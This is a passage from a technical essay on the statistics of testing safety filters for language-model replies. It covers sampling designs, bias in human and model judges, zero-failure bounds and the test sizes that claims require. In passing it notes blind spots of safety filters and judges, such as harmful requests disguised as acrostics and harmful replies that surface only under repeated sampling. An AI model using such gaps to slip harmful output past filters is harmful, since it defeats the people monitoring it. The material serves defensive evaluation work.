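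Suppose 10,000 of the allowed drafts scored near the threshold. The tester labels 1,000 of them and finds 4 harmful, which suggests about 40 in the whole stratum. The other 990,000 had low scores. The tester labels 2,000 of those and finds none harmful. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a harmful rate of up to about 0.15%, or roughly 1,480 drafts. The stratum that looks safest therefore accounts for nearly all the uncertainty. If it contained 10 harmful drafts, a sample of 2,000 would include at least one of them only about 2% of the time.

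The estimate stays unbiased because the tester knows each draft's chance of selection and weights the draft by the inverse of that chance. A harmful draft near the threshold counts as 10 drafts, since the tester labelled one in ten. A harmful draft from the low-score stratum would count as 495, so finding one would raise the estimate from 40 to 535.

Dobi and colleagues use a smoother version of this design. An item's probability of being drawn rises with its views and with a risk score from other models, and a small added constant keeps every item eligible. In production, this raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 compared with sampling by views alone. In their simulations, a poorer risk score widened the confidence interval by up to 63% but barely changed the estimate. The setting that relied most heavily on the score gave an interval 2.9 times as wide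 as the recommended setting did, because a few items with huge weights dominated the result.

Sampling by the filter's own score works well for near misses but badly for blind spots. If a classifier does not recognise a lethal dose, it gives the draft a low score, and the draft ends up among the 990,000. A different model's score, or a simple search for drafts that mention doses, could pick out part of that group for heavier sampling.

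Some services also report too little detail to form fine strata. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a comparison of 19 filters, omitted score-based measures because many services, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, do not expose explicit scores. Levels such as "low" and "medium" are a rough substitute. If Microsoft's threshold is set at medium, then of the drafts the filter lets through, those it grades as low severity are the closest to being blocked.

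### Languages, long conversations and local vocabulary

A filter can have a low overall miss rate and still hardly protect one group of users. Suppose 2% of the health service's replies are in Polish, which is not one of the eight languages Microsoft tested. A simple random sample of 3,000 drafts would contain about 60 in Polish. Even if all 60 were harmless, almost 5% of the Polish replies could still be harmful. Making Polish a separate stratum and labelling several hundred drafts from it would reduce this uncertainty, and weighting would keep the extra drafts from distorting the overall estimate.

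The sample needs a separate stratum for long conversations because many filters examine only the latest message or exchange. Ming and colleagues train theirs on single requests and single exchanges, so it is unclear how well they perform on longer conversations. The labeller must also see more of the conversation than the filter does. If a parent mentions a baby's weight in the second message and the model recommends an adult dose in the ninth, the reply is dangerous, but a labeller who saw only that reply would probably mark it harmless.

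The third candidate is vocabulary specific to the customer. Patients use brand names, abbreviations and nicknames for medicines that may be rare in a general classifier's training data. Staff who answer users' questions can list these terms, and drafts that contain them can form a stratum.

To find topics that nobody has listed, Ming and colleagues measure how far each conversation lies from the ten nearest examples in the filter's training data. They keep conversations whose distance is above the 99th percentile, group similar ones, and send a group to human reviewers once it has at least 30 members. A customer without access to the training data could measure the distance from its own earlier test items instead. This method identifies strata, but the tester still needs a random sample from each to estimate a rate. It would also overlook many rare harms. If the health service's 50 misses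 a month involve a dozen topics, few of those topics will reach 30 members.

Dobi and colleagues draw one sample and record the attributes of every item, such as the viewer's country, so that they can calculate rates for many groups without sampling again. A tester should do the same, but cannot give every combination of attributes its own quota. Three languages, two conversation lengths, two kinds of vocabulary and two score bands already make 24 strata, and 3,000 labels would leave 125 for each. The hazard analysis can help the tester decide which strata should get more labels.

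### Human disagreement

The tester has to decide what the labels describe before anyone labels the sample. Many benchmarks label the prompt, but a reply filter should catch harmful replies. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled 1,050 pairs of prompts and replies, and their verdicts matched the existing prompt labels only 61% and 57% of the time. Most of the disagreement came from malicious prompts with safe replies. If a tester scored the filter against the prompt labels, it would be marked as missing harm every time it correctly allowed a refusal to a malicious prompt.

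The two people also disagreed with each other. They gave the same verdict on 92.6% of the pairs, but high raw agreement is easy to achieve when most items are plainly harmless. One person marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other marked 103. These figures imply that both marked the same 93 pairs as harmful, out of 171 that at least one of them had marked. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.664.

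Labellers are likely to disagree more near the threshold, where the stratified sample is concentrated. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes how human labellers relabelled borderline prompts that a strong filter had misclassified in WildGuardMix, a public dataset. They reached a kappa of only 0.55. Even so, replacing the original labels with theirs raised a trained classifier's average F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 0.800 to 0.811. The gain is small, but it suggests that some of the filter's apparent errors were errors in the benchmark.

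The right response depends on why labellers disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes operational failure, policy ambiguity and value pluralism. A labeller who judges the prompt when asked to judge the reply needs better instructions. If the policy does not cover a reply that refuses to give a dose but explains where to look it up, the operator has to amend the policy. Sometimes labellers understand both the task and the policy and still disagree, for example about how frankly a service should discuss sex. *PluriHarms* (2026) criticises treating such disagreement as noise and averaging it away. The operator can choose whose judgement counts, but it should record that choice and report how the miss rate would change under another reasonable choice. With only 4 harmful drafts in the near-threshold sample, relabelling one as harmless lowers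 the estimate from 40 to 30.

Several reviewers label more accurately than one. Dobi and colleagues compared trained reviewers' labels with labels settled by policy experts, and the majority label of three reviewers scored about 3 points higher on F1 than a single reviewer's. Reviewers should not see the filter's verdict, because seeing a verdict pulls people towards it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed an automated judge's verdict.

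### When the judge is wrong

People cannot read a million replies, so many testers use a language model as the judge. Suppose the health service delivers 1,000,000 replies in a month, 50 of which are harmful, and a judge reads them all. It flags 90% of the harmful replies and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Judge flags | Judge clears |
|---|---|---|
| 50 harmful replies | 45 | 5 |
| 999,950 harmless replies | About 10,000 | About 989,950 |

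The judge reports about 10,045 misses, roughly 200 times the real number, even though it labels 99% of the replies correctly. Dobi and colleagues give a milder case, in which 0.1% of the content breaks the policy and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. About half of the flagged items are still false alarms.

Many real judges have false-alarm rates well above 1%. In *SARSteer* (2025), people checked 500 replies and considered 314 safe. The model judge flagged 43 of those, or 14%, and missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. *SARSteer* treats the judge's figures as upper bounds on attack success, which is reasonable when more than a third of the replies are harmful. On the health service's traffic, the same false-alarm rate would produce about 137,000 false alarms a month. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven automated judges on 35,508 replies to transformed Chinese-language queries,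 and one of them, PolyGuard, flagged 68.88% of the safe replies. The reference labels in that test came partly from a model, and experts audited only samples, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Human labellers also mark some harmless drafts as harmful. If a labeller does this with 1% of harmless drafts, the 1,000 near-threshold drafts will yield about 10 false alarms on top of the 4 real misses, and the estimated number of misses in the stratum will rise from 40 to 140. A second labeller should therefore check every draft that the first marks as harmful.

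If the judge's error rates are known, a formula from epidemiology, published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978, removes the bias:

true harmful share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Sensitivity is the share of harmful items that the judge correctly flags. The formula works well when harm is common. The health service's filter blocks 10,940 drafts a month, of which 950 are harmful. Blocked drafts often contain alarming words, so suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of the harmless drafts in this group, while its sensitivity remains 90%. It then flags 1,355 of the blocked drafts, or 12.4%. The corrected share is (0.124 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or about 8.7%, which matches the 950 drafts that are actually harmful.

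Using the 1% false-alarm rate from the delivered replies would instead give about 1,400 harmful drafts among those blocked. With the same 50 misses, the miss rate would appear to be 3.5% rather than 5%. The judge's error rates therefore have to come from the same kind of drafts as the verdicts they correct.

The correction is valid in theory but nearly useless for delivered replies, because finding 50 misses among 10,045 flags requires knowing the false-alarm rate almost exactly. Even if people labelled 10,000 harmless replies, a false-alarm rate of 1% would be uncertain by about 0.2 percentage points either way. On a million replies, that is about 2,000 flags, forty times the number of real misses. The corrected figure can even be negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports negative rates in three out of four cases for a film catalogue, where the estimate of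 the judge's false-alarm rate was based on three labels.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for the corrected rate that accounts for uncertainty in both the judge's error rates and the test sample. They also show how to divide human labels between correct and incorrect answers, starting with perhaps ten of each and adding more where they would narrow the interval most. In one of their examples, about 200 human labels narrow the interval to less than 10 percentage points. An interval that wide could help a tester estimate how many blocked drafts were harmful, but it is far too wide for counting misses in the delivered replies. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) covers how to test whether a failure rate is below a set threshold when the judge is imperfect.

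Researchers disagree about which correction is safest. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula because it remains unbiased when the proportion of harm differs between the test and the human-labelled set, but this holds only if the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that they can change a great deal. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. The formula divides by this result, so a small value greatly magnifies any error in the other figures. In Fiedler's case study, using the same error rates for two models produced a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that safety judges can also become unreliable when the attack, the model or the type of harm changes.

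An alternative, called prediction-powered inference, starts from a small sample labelled by people and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = human rate in the small sample + λ × (judge's rate in the large sample − judge's rate in the small sample)

The factor λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. In Fiedler's simulations, this method performed better than the formula when the judge was weak. Lee and colleagues point out that the method can be biased if the small sample comes from different material. A tester with access to the customer's traffic can prevent this bias by drawing both samples from it at random, which seems easier than ensuring that a judge's error rates never change. Two configurations of the filter let through different drafts, so each needs its own human labels.

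A judge could also decline to answer when it is unsure. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses answers whose correctness is already known to set an uncertainty threshold, so that with 95% confidence the judge's error rate on the answers it accepts stays below a chosen limit. A judge that is too uncertain searches the web and tries again, then abstains if it is still uncertain. Measured error rates stayed within the limit throughout the tests on factual questions. However, with the limit at 5%, no judge gave a verdict on more than 21% of the items, and several gave almost none. The proof also applies to thresholds fixed in advance, whereas the main experiments searched for the best pair of thresholds. The paper reports a stricter version that allows for this search.

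They did not test safety judgements. A limit on overall error would also be of little use for the health service's delivered replies. A judge that called every reply harmless would misclassify 50 in 1,000,000, an error rate of 0.005%, and so would meet the 5% limit without finding any harmful replies. A useful guarantee would have to limit the share of harmful replies that the judge clears. People would also have to label the cases on which the judge abstains. If the tester dropped those cases, the miss rate would cover only the easy drafts.

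### A judge with the filter's blind spots

All these corrections become unreliable if the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the filter. Suppose a judge recognises all 950 harmful drafts that the health service's filter blocked, but only 25 of the 50 that it missed. The judge's sensitivity across all 1,000 harmful drafts is 97.5%, but the tester would report a miss rate of 25 ÷ 975 = 2.6% instead of 5%. Correcting both counts for a sensitivity of 97.5% would leave that figure unchanged. The tester needs to know the judge's sensitivity on the drafts the filter missed, which here is 50%.

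Evidence from other tasks suggests this worry is realistic. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language-model judges with two classifier-like models that grade answers against a list of criteria. When one of the classifiers was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. The two kinds of model work quite differently, much like a scored classifier and a language model that judges its output.

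Choosing a judge from another company may help only a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. Adding judges does not solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models from seven families provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

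Safety judges also share blind spots. *Who Judges the Judges?* includes requests that hide their content in an acrostic, where the first letters of the lines spell out a message. Acrostics produced more unsafe replies than any other disguise in the test, but for one type of acrostic, the seven judges recognised between 0.67% and 13.81% of the unsafe replies. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found language models poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and inconsistent when the same reply was translated or paraphrased. A health service with Polish-speaking users may well face both weaknesses, and its filter may have them too.

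To measure the judge's sensitivity to harmful drafts that the filter allowed, the tester needs examples of such drafts, which are scarce. The stratified sample yielded four from 3,000 labels. Drafts found through complaints or written for the test can reveal a blind spot that the judge shares with the filter, but they do not show how common it is in the traffic. A model judge can still help to choose which drafts people read, provided that they also read a random share of the drafts it clears. For the low-score stratum in particular, the bound on the number of misses should be based on human labels.

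## How many tests a claim about the miss rate needs

A tester for the health service draws 10 harmful drafts at random, and the filter blocks all 10, an observed miss rate of zero. A filter that misses 5% of harmful drafts would also block 10 in a row about 60% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence against a miss rate of 5%. The strength of the evidence depends on how often a worse filter would also block every draft, which the tester can calculate before running the test.

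### From a clean result to an upper bound

A filter with miss rate m blocks any one harmful draft with probability 1 − m. If the drafts are independent, it blocks n of them with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. At a miss rate of 5%, this probability falls just below 5% when n reaches 59. After 59 drafts without a miss, the tester can therefore rule out miss rates of 5% or more at 95% confidence, because a filter that bad would have produced the result less than one time in twenty. For any n, the upper bound is the miss rate at which a clean result has a probability of exactly 5%:

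(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The rule of three approximates the upper bound as 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small m, the logarithm of 1 − m is about −m. For 59 drafts, the rule gives 5.08%, while the exact bound is 4.95%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

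The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this reasoning to tests with misses. After k misses, the upper bound is the miss rate at which k or fewer misses would have a probability of 5%. For one miss, the equation is

(1 − m)ⁿ + n × m × (1 − m)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05,

where the two terms are the probabilities of no miss and of exactly one. Solving such equations for a ceiling of 5% gives the test plans below.

| Misses allowed | Harmful drafts needed | Chance that a filter missing 1% passes |
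|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

A filter with a 5% miss rate passes each of these tests just under 5% of the time. The longer tests fail fewer good filters, whereas a filter with a 1% miss rate fails the shortest test almost half the time.

The tester must choose a plan in advance. Suppose a tester starts with 59 drafts and, if there is one miss, continues to 93 to try to pass the second plan. A filter that misses 5% then has a 7.5% chance of passing at one stage or the other. If the tester may also continue to 124, the chance rises to 9.3%.

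Published intervals are not all comparable. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses two-sided Clopper–Pearson intervals, which divide the permitted error between an upper and a lower limit. With 59 clean drafts, a two-sided 95% interval has an upper limit of 6.1%, and 72 clean drafts are needed to bring it below 5%. A tester who needs only an upper limit can use the one-sided bound but should say so. The paper's samples also all came from one fixed prompt, so its bounds cover only the randomness in a model's answers to that prompt.

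The health service sets limits stricter than 5% for some failures. It tolerates one severely harmful reply a month, which at 100 severe drafts a month allows a miss rate of 1%. Showing that the filter meets this limit requires 299 severe drafts without a miss, or about three months of traffic. Showing that it over-blocks no more than 0.2% of urgent answers requires 1,497 such answers without an error, which is also about three months of traffic. Both tests take this long because, by the rule of three, showing that something happens less than once a month requires about three months without it. The 10% limit for minor harm requires 29 drafts without a miss, which is about a day of traffic.

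### Testing the residual rate directly

With a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a miss rate of 5%, the residual rate is 5 in 100,000. A tester could check the residual rate without measuring the other two, by drawing exchanges at random and counting how often a harmful reply reached the user. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 5 in 100,000 would take about 59,900 exchanges without a failure, from (1 − 0.00005)ⁿ = 0.05. That is roughly a thousand times the 59 drafts needed for the miss rate.

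Most of this difference comes from reading harmless drafts. A random sample of 59,900 exchanges contains about 60 harmful drafts, so both tests try the filter on about the same number of harmful drafts. The shorter test saves work only if the tester has another source of harmful drafts that represents those in the service's traffic, including the kinds the filter tends to miss. Otherwise someone has to read about 59,000 random drafts to find 59 harmful ones, which amounts to the direct test.

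The shortcut also needs an upper bound on the base rate. Suppose people label 10,000 random drafts and find 10 harmful ones. The upper bound on the base rate is then about 1.7 in 1,000. Multiplying it by 5% gives a residual rate of at most 8.5 in 100,000, but two 95% bounds together guarantee only 90% confidence. To guarantee 95%, the tester can compute each bound at 97.5%, which takes 72 clean drafts instead of 59 and raises the bound on the residual rate to about 9.2 in 100,000. Both bounds on the residual rate apply only while the base rate stays the same.

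Multiplying upper bounds also tends to overstate the harm, because the product is realistic only if both rates are near their bounds at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three figures makes the result more conservative than the intended 5% level.

Upper bounds can mislead in comparisons too. If one filter blocks all 59 harmful drafts in its tests and another blocks all 299, their upper bounds on the miss rate are 5% and 1%. An operator who entered these bounds into a cost calculation as if they were estimates would treat the less-tested filter as five times worse. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* similarly argues that a bound chosen to be conservative may backfire in later calculations, and recommends using the full range of uncertainty.

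### How the cost of error sets the standard

A 95% confidence level does not mean a 95% probability that the filter meets the limit. The 5% is the chance that a bad filter produces a clean result, but a good filter may not produce one very often either. Suppose the tester wants to know whether the filter misses 5% or half of that. A clean result on 59 drafts has a probability of 4.8% if the miss rate is 5%, and 22.5% if it is 2.5%. Dividing one by the other gives a likelihood ratio of 0.22:

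likelihood ratio = [(1 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.025)]⁵⁹ = 0.22

The tester multiplies the odds that the filter is the bad one by this ratio. If the odds were even, they become 0.22 to 1, so there is still an 18% probability that the filter's miss rate is 5%.

Whether 18% is acceptable depends on the costs. Kaur defines a loss ratio L, the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. Releasing the system is the cheaper course once the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1/L, so the test must produce a likelihood ratio of at most

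1 ÷ (L × prior odds).

If releasing a bad filter would do 100 times as much harm as a needless delay, and the filter is equally likely to be good or bad before the test, the ratio must be 0.01 or lower. That takes 178 clean drafts instead of 59. If the operator already had reason to put the probability of a bad filter at one in four, 135 would be enough.

The likelihood ratio is also a fairer way to interpret a test with one miss. A single miss in 59 drafts raises the upper bound to 7.8%, so the filter fails. But a filter that misses 5% would have missed about three of the 59, and the likelihood ratio of 0.44 still favours the better filter. Kaur finds the same pattern for a test of 520 prompts that compares a harm rate with half that rate. If the higher rate is above about 0.27%, a single harmful reply is evidence for the lower rate. If the higher rate is below about 0.13%, a single harmful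 reply supports it more strongly than a clean result would support the lower rate.

### What public test suites can establish

Kaur applied this arithmetic to eight suites used to evaluate the safety of language models. In these suites, each trial is a prompt and each failure is a harmful reply, but the same calculation applies to a filter if each trial is a harmful draft and each failure is a miss. Kaur defines the false-certification probability as the probability that a system with a given harm rate produces a clean result. For AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, it is 0.5% at a harm rate of 1 in 100, 59.4% at 1 in 1,000 and 94.9% at 1 in 10,000. For the largest of the eight, a 2,100-question Chinese subset of SafetyBench, it is still 12.2% at 1 in 1,000.

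The table shows how many independent trials without a failure each claim requires. The likelihood ratios compare the rate at the top of the column with half that rate.

| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the higher rate halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds cut to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
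| Odds cut to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Each tenfold reduction in the miss rate requires about ten times as many trials. Kaur concludes that public suites are adequate for common harms but far from adequate for rare ones. At a miss rate of 1 in 100, seven of the eight suites are large enough to keep false certification below 5%.

However, Kaur's statement that current suites support every claim at that rate depends on the largest one. AdvBench's 520 prompts are too few to cut the odds to a hundredth. The SafetyBench subset has enough items, but it is a multiple-choice knowledge test and is not designed to elicit harmful replies. XSTest, the only suite too small for the 5% standard, measures how often a model refuses safe prompts. Kaur acknowledges these differences and justifies the comparison by saying that people cite all eight for the same kind of claim. The harm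 rates are also assumptions, so the audit shows what a suite of a given size could establish, not how safe any model is.

Comparing two systems takes more tests than setting an upper limit on one system's miss rate. A tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. A test using AdvBench would detect that difference only 22.6% of the time. An operator who tests two versions of a filter on a few hundred drafts and finds no significant difference has therefore learned little about whether the new version is worse.

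There is also a boundary below which no affordable test can certify anything. If the largest feasible test has N trials, a clean result can bring the likelihood ratio down to a required value τ only for rates above about

−ln(τ) ÷ (N × (1 − r)),

where r is the lower rate divided by the higher one, or 0.5 in these examples. With 100,000 trials and a standard that merely halves the odds, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular kind of harm is rarer than this, since nobody has measured most of these rates, but argues that if one is, the developer should stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other evidence.

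The boundary is much higher for a small operator. Even if the health service found and labelled all 1,000 of its harmful drafts in a month, and the filter blocked every one, the result could cut the odds to a hundredth only for miss rates above about 0.9%. Kaur notes that a stricter judge, which also counts borderline replies, raises the measured harm rate and may lift it above the boundary. This helps only if the tester knows how often dangerous replies accompany borderline ones.

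### Near-copies in the sample

All these numbers assume independent trials, but many test sets contain several versions of the same item. A tester might write 30 templates about medicine doses and make 10 variants of each by changing the drug or the wording. If the filter recognises one variant, it will probably recognise the others, so 300 drafts provide less information than 300 unrelated ones. The usual correction is the design effect:

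design effect = 1 + (variants per template − 1) × correlation

With 10 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the design effect is 1.9. Even this weak correlation nearly halves the effective sample size, from 300 tests to 158 (300 / 1.9). With 25 variants per template and the same correlation, the effective sample size is only about 29% of the number of tests.

Kaur advises against putting the effective size of 158 into the Clopper–Pearson formula. The exact bound applies to a whole number of independent trials, whereas the effective size comes from matching the variance of an average, which does not determine the probability of a clean result. A better method is to model the dependence directly, for example with a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own miss rate and these rates vary around an average. If the average is 5% and the correlation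 is 0.1, a test of 60 drafts from six templates produces a clean result about 12% of the time, compared with about 5% if the drafts were independent. The tester needs nine templates, or 90 drafts, to bring this below 5%, while the effective-size shortcut would require about 112 drafts. The shortcut is too cautious in this case, but its result is still not an exact bound.

Kaur asks testers to estimate the correlation from the run or state an upper limit for it. If the filter misses nothing, testers can't estimate the correlation from that run because every result is the same. They then have to get the limit from earlier tests that did contain misses, or avoid needing one by using only one variant of each template. The equivalent for real traffic is to take one harmful draft from each user, since a user who repeats a question may receive the same dangerous answer several times.

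Published reports often leave out the information needed to make such corrections. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. These counts put the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of harmful outcomes and trials, and none reported with the correlation between trials.

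Kaur's reporting template has 22 fields for each category of harm. They include the unit that counts as one trial, the exact numbers of trials and failures, the number of responses per prompt and the correlation between those responses. The tester gives both the exact bound on the nominal counts and a bound that models the dependence. Other fields record the loss ratio, the prior odds, the likelihood ratio achieved and the strongest claim that the test supports. For 299 severe drafts without a miss, the health service would report an upper bound of 1% and a likelihood ratio of 0.22. The bound meets the 95% convention, but a reader who saw only the bound could easily miss that the likelihood ratio is well above the 0.01 that a loss ratio of 100 requires at even prior odds.

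### The older argument from aviation

Engineers had reached similar conclusions about aircraft software by the early 1990s. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that, for an observer with no relevant prior beliefs, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failure. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure to give the program an even chance of another billion. Similarly, if every miss rate for the filter was equally likely beforehand, then after 59 clean drafts the chance that the next 59 will also be clean is 60/119, or about 50%.

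In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long such tests would take. A probability of failure of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight implies a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

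Repairing each fault and extrapolating the improvement does not avoid the problem. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command and control system, the total test time after 40 failures and repairs was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130, it was 70 times. Testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults early, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them achieves less. A repair can also introduce a new fault. If the health service adds a rule after a miss and runs the same drafts again, a clean result shows only that the rule catches those drafts. The operator needs a fresh sample to make a claim about the revised filter.

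A trial of a content filter takes less time than a trial of flight software. Butler and Finelli grant that testing can demonstrate even extremely low failure rates for a system that operates rarely but takes little time to test. To show that its filter misses fewer than 1 in 100,000 severe drafts, the limit implied by aviation's standard, the health service would need 299,572 trials without a miss. The filter could process that many drafts in about eight hours, at a tenth of a second each, but collecting that many severe drafts from the service's own traffic would take about 250 years.

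Synthetic drafts could fill the gap, but someone or something would still have to judge them correctly. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the method of judging the results had become more important. They added that their earlier paper, contrary to a common misreading, had set no universal numerical limit on the claims that testing can support, because those claims depend on the system, the available evidence and the budget.

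Adding a second filter does not reduce the number of tests needed either. If two filters each miss 1% of harmful drafts and their errors are independent, together they miss 1 in 10,000. Testing each filter separately takes a few hundred drafts, but confirming the joint rate takes 29,956, the same as for a single filter that misses 1 in 10,000. Butler and Finelli warn against inferring independence from the absence of joint failures in a feasible test. In one of their examples, separate programs each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

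Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, go further and argue that any prediction of a language model's overall reliability from a limited set of tests depends on an unverifiable assumption about the distribution of its errors. This is too strong for a random sample, where the binomial bound is valid however the misses are spread across topics, because the sample has the same expected mix as the traffic. Their objection does apply to a hand-picked sample and to claims about next month's traffic.

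### Prior evidence and harder tests

One reply to the 1993 argument is that a tester rarely starts with no evidence. The provider may have tested the filter on other traffic, or the operator may have used an earlier version for years. Browne's *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* cites a Bayesian version of the rule of three in which the upper bound is 3/(n + b), where b is the number of clean trials the prior evidence is worth.

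The formula can be used to check how much the evidence contributes. To claim a miss rate below 1% on severe drafts after testing only 59 of them instead of 299, the health service needs b = 240. With the kind of prior that fits this formula, the tester must already be 91% sure before the test that the filter meets the 1% limit. If the filter catches all 59 drafts, this rises to 95%. In a more extreme example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer puts the chance that a program will run for a million hours at about 46% before the test and 50% after 1,000 hours without a failure.

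A prior of 91% is plausible. If ten similar filters had all met the limit, a formula used by Littlewood and Strigini would give the next one an 11 in 12 chance (92%) of meeting it. But the operator would have to show that each of the ten met the limit and that the new filter resembles them, and there is no accepted measure of similarity for software. The provider's own confidence is a weak substitute for that evidence. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents are often wrong. Prior evidence can reasonably replace a few hundred trials for a miss rate of 1 in 100. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, it would have to replace hundreds of thousands, and the conclusion would rest almost entirely on the prior.

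The other reply is to use harder tests. Kaur shows that how much evidence a clean result provides depends on how differently safe and unsafe systems perform on the test. If a procedure finds a failure in an unsafe system 90% of the time and in a safe one 10% of the time, a single clean run provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the figures are 90% and 85%, five clean runs provide less evidence than that single run. Kaur's numbers are illustrative, and each run must be a complete, independent repetition of the procedure, however many prompts it contains.

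The health service could apply this idea to wrong doses. Suppose its filter has a custom rule for doses, and the tester writes subtle examples that the filter misses half the time without the rule. If a working rule would reduce this to 5%, eight examples without a miss would cut the odds that the rule is not working to less than a hundredth of what they were. The filter without the rule is what Kaur calls a positive control, a system known to have the fault. The 5% figure is harder to justify, because it requires a filter whose rule is known to work.

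These eight examples test for one fault, so they do not establish that the filter misses fewer than 1% of the severe drafts in the service's traffic. That traffic may include overdose advice in Polish, which the dose rule never covered. Structural engineers can often infer that a beam that holds a heavy load will also hold a light one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software generally lacks this continuity, so passing a stressful test does not guarantee success under ordinary conditions. A filter might catch every disguised dose and still let through a plain one written with an unfamiliar brand name.

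## Estimating failures too rare for ordinary tests

Failures occur only at their natural rate in an ordinary test, so showing that a failure occurs less than once in 10,000 trials takes almost 30,000 trials without a failure. Several newer methods need fewer trials, but most of them estimate how often a language model gives a harmful reply to one particular prompt with no filter in place. An operator needs the residual rate, which counts only the harmful replies that get past the filter.

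The tester can run the filter, in the configuration under test, on every harmful draft that the method produces, and count as failures only the drafts it allows. This is safer than multiplying the estimated rate of harmful drafts by the filter's overall miss rate, because the filter may miss wrong doses far more often than other harm. The tester also has to repeat the estimate for many prompts and weight each result by the prompt's share of the traffic, counting a prompt that the prompt filter blocks as zero.

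### Repeating the same prompt

A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities it calculates, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) collected 100 replies per prompt and found an average failure rate of 5.5% at temperature 0, the least random setting, and 7.6% at temperature 1. If a prompt fails 5.5% of the time, a test of three replies will miss the problem about 84% of the time, while a test of 100 replies will almost always catch it.

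However, an average of 5.5% could also mean that about one prompt in eighteen fails every time and the rest never do, and then a single reply per prompt would have been enough. Repetition is also of limited use, because even a hundred clean replies to a prompt leave an upper bound of about 3% on its failure rate.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and sent each one 10,000 times to five models tuned to refuse such requests. They added no jailbreaks. For comparison, they also collected one "greedy" reply per request, in which the model always picks the most probable token.

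| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

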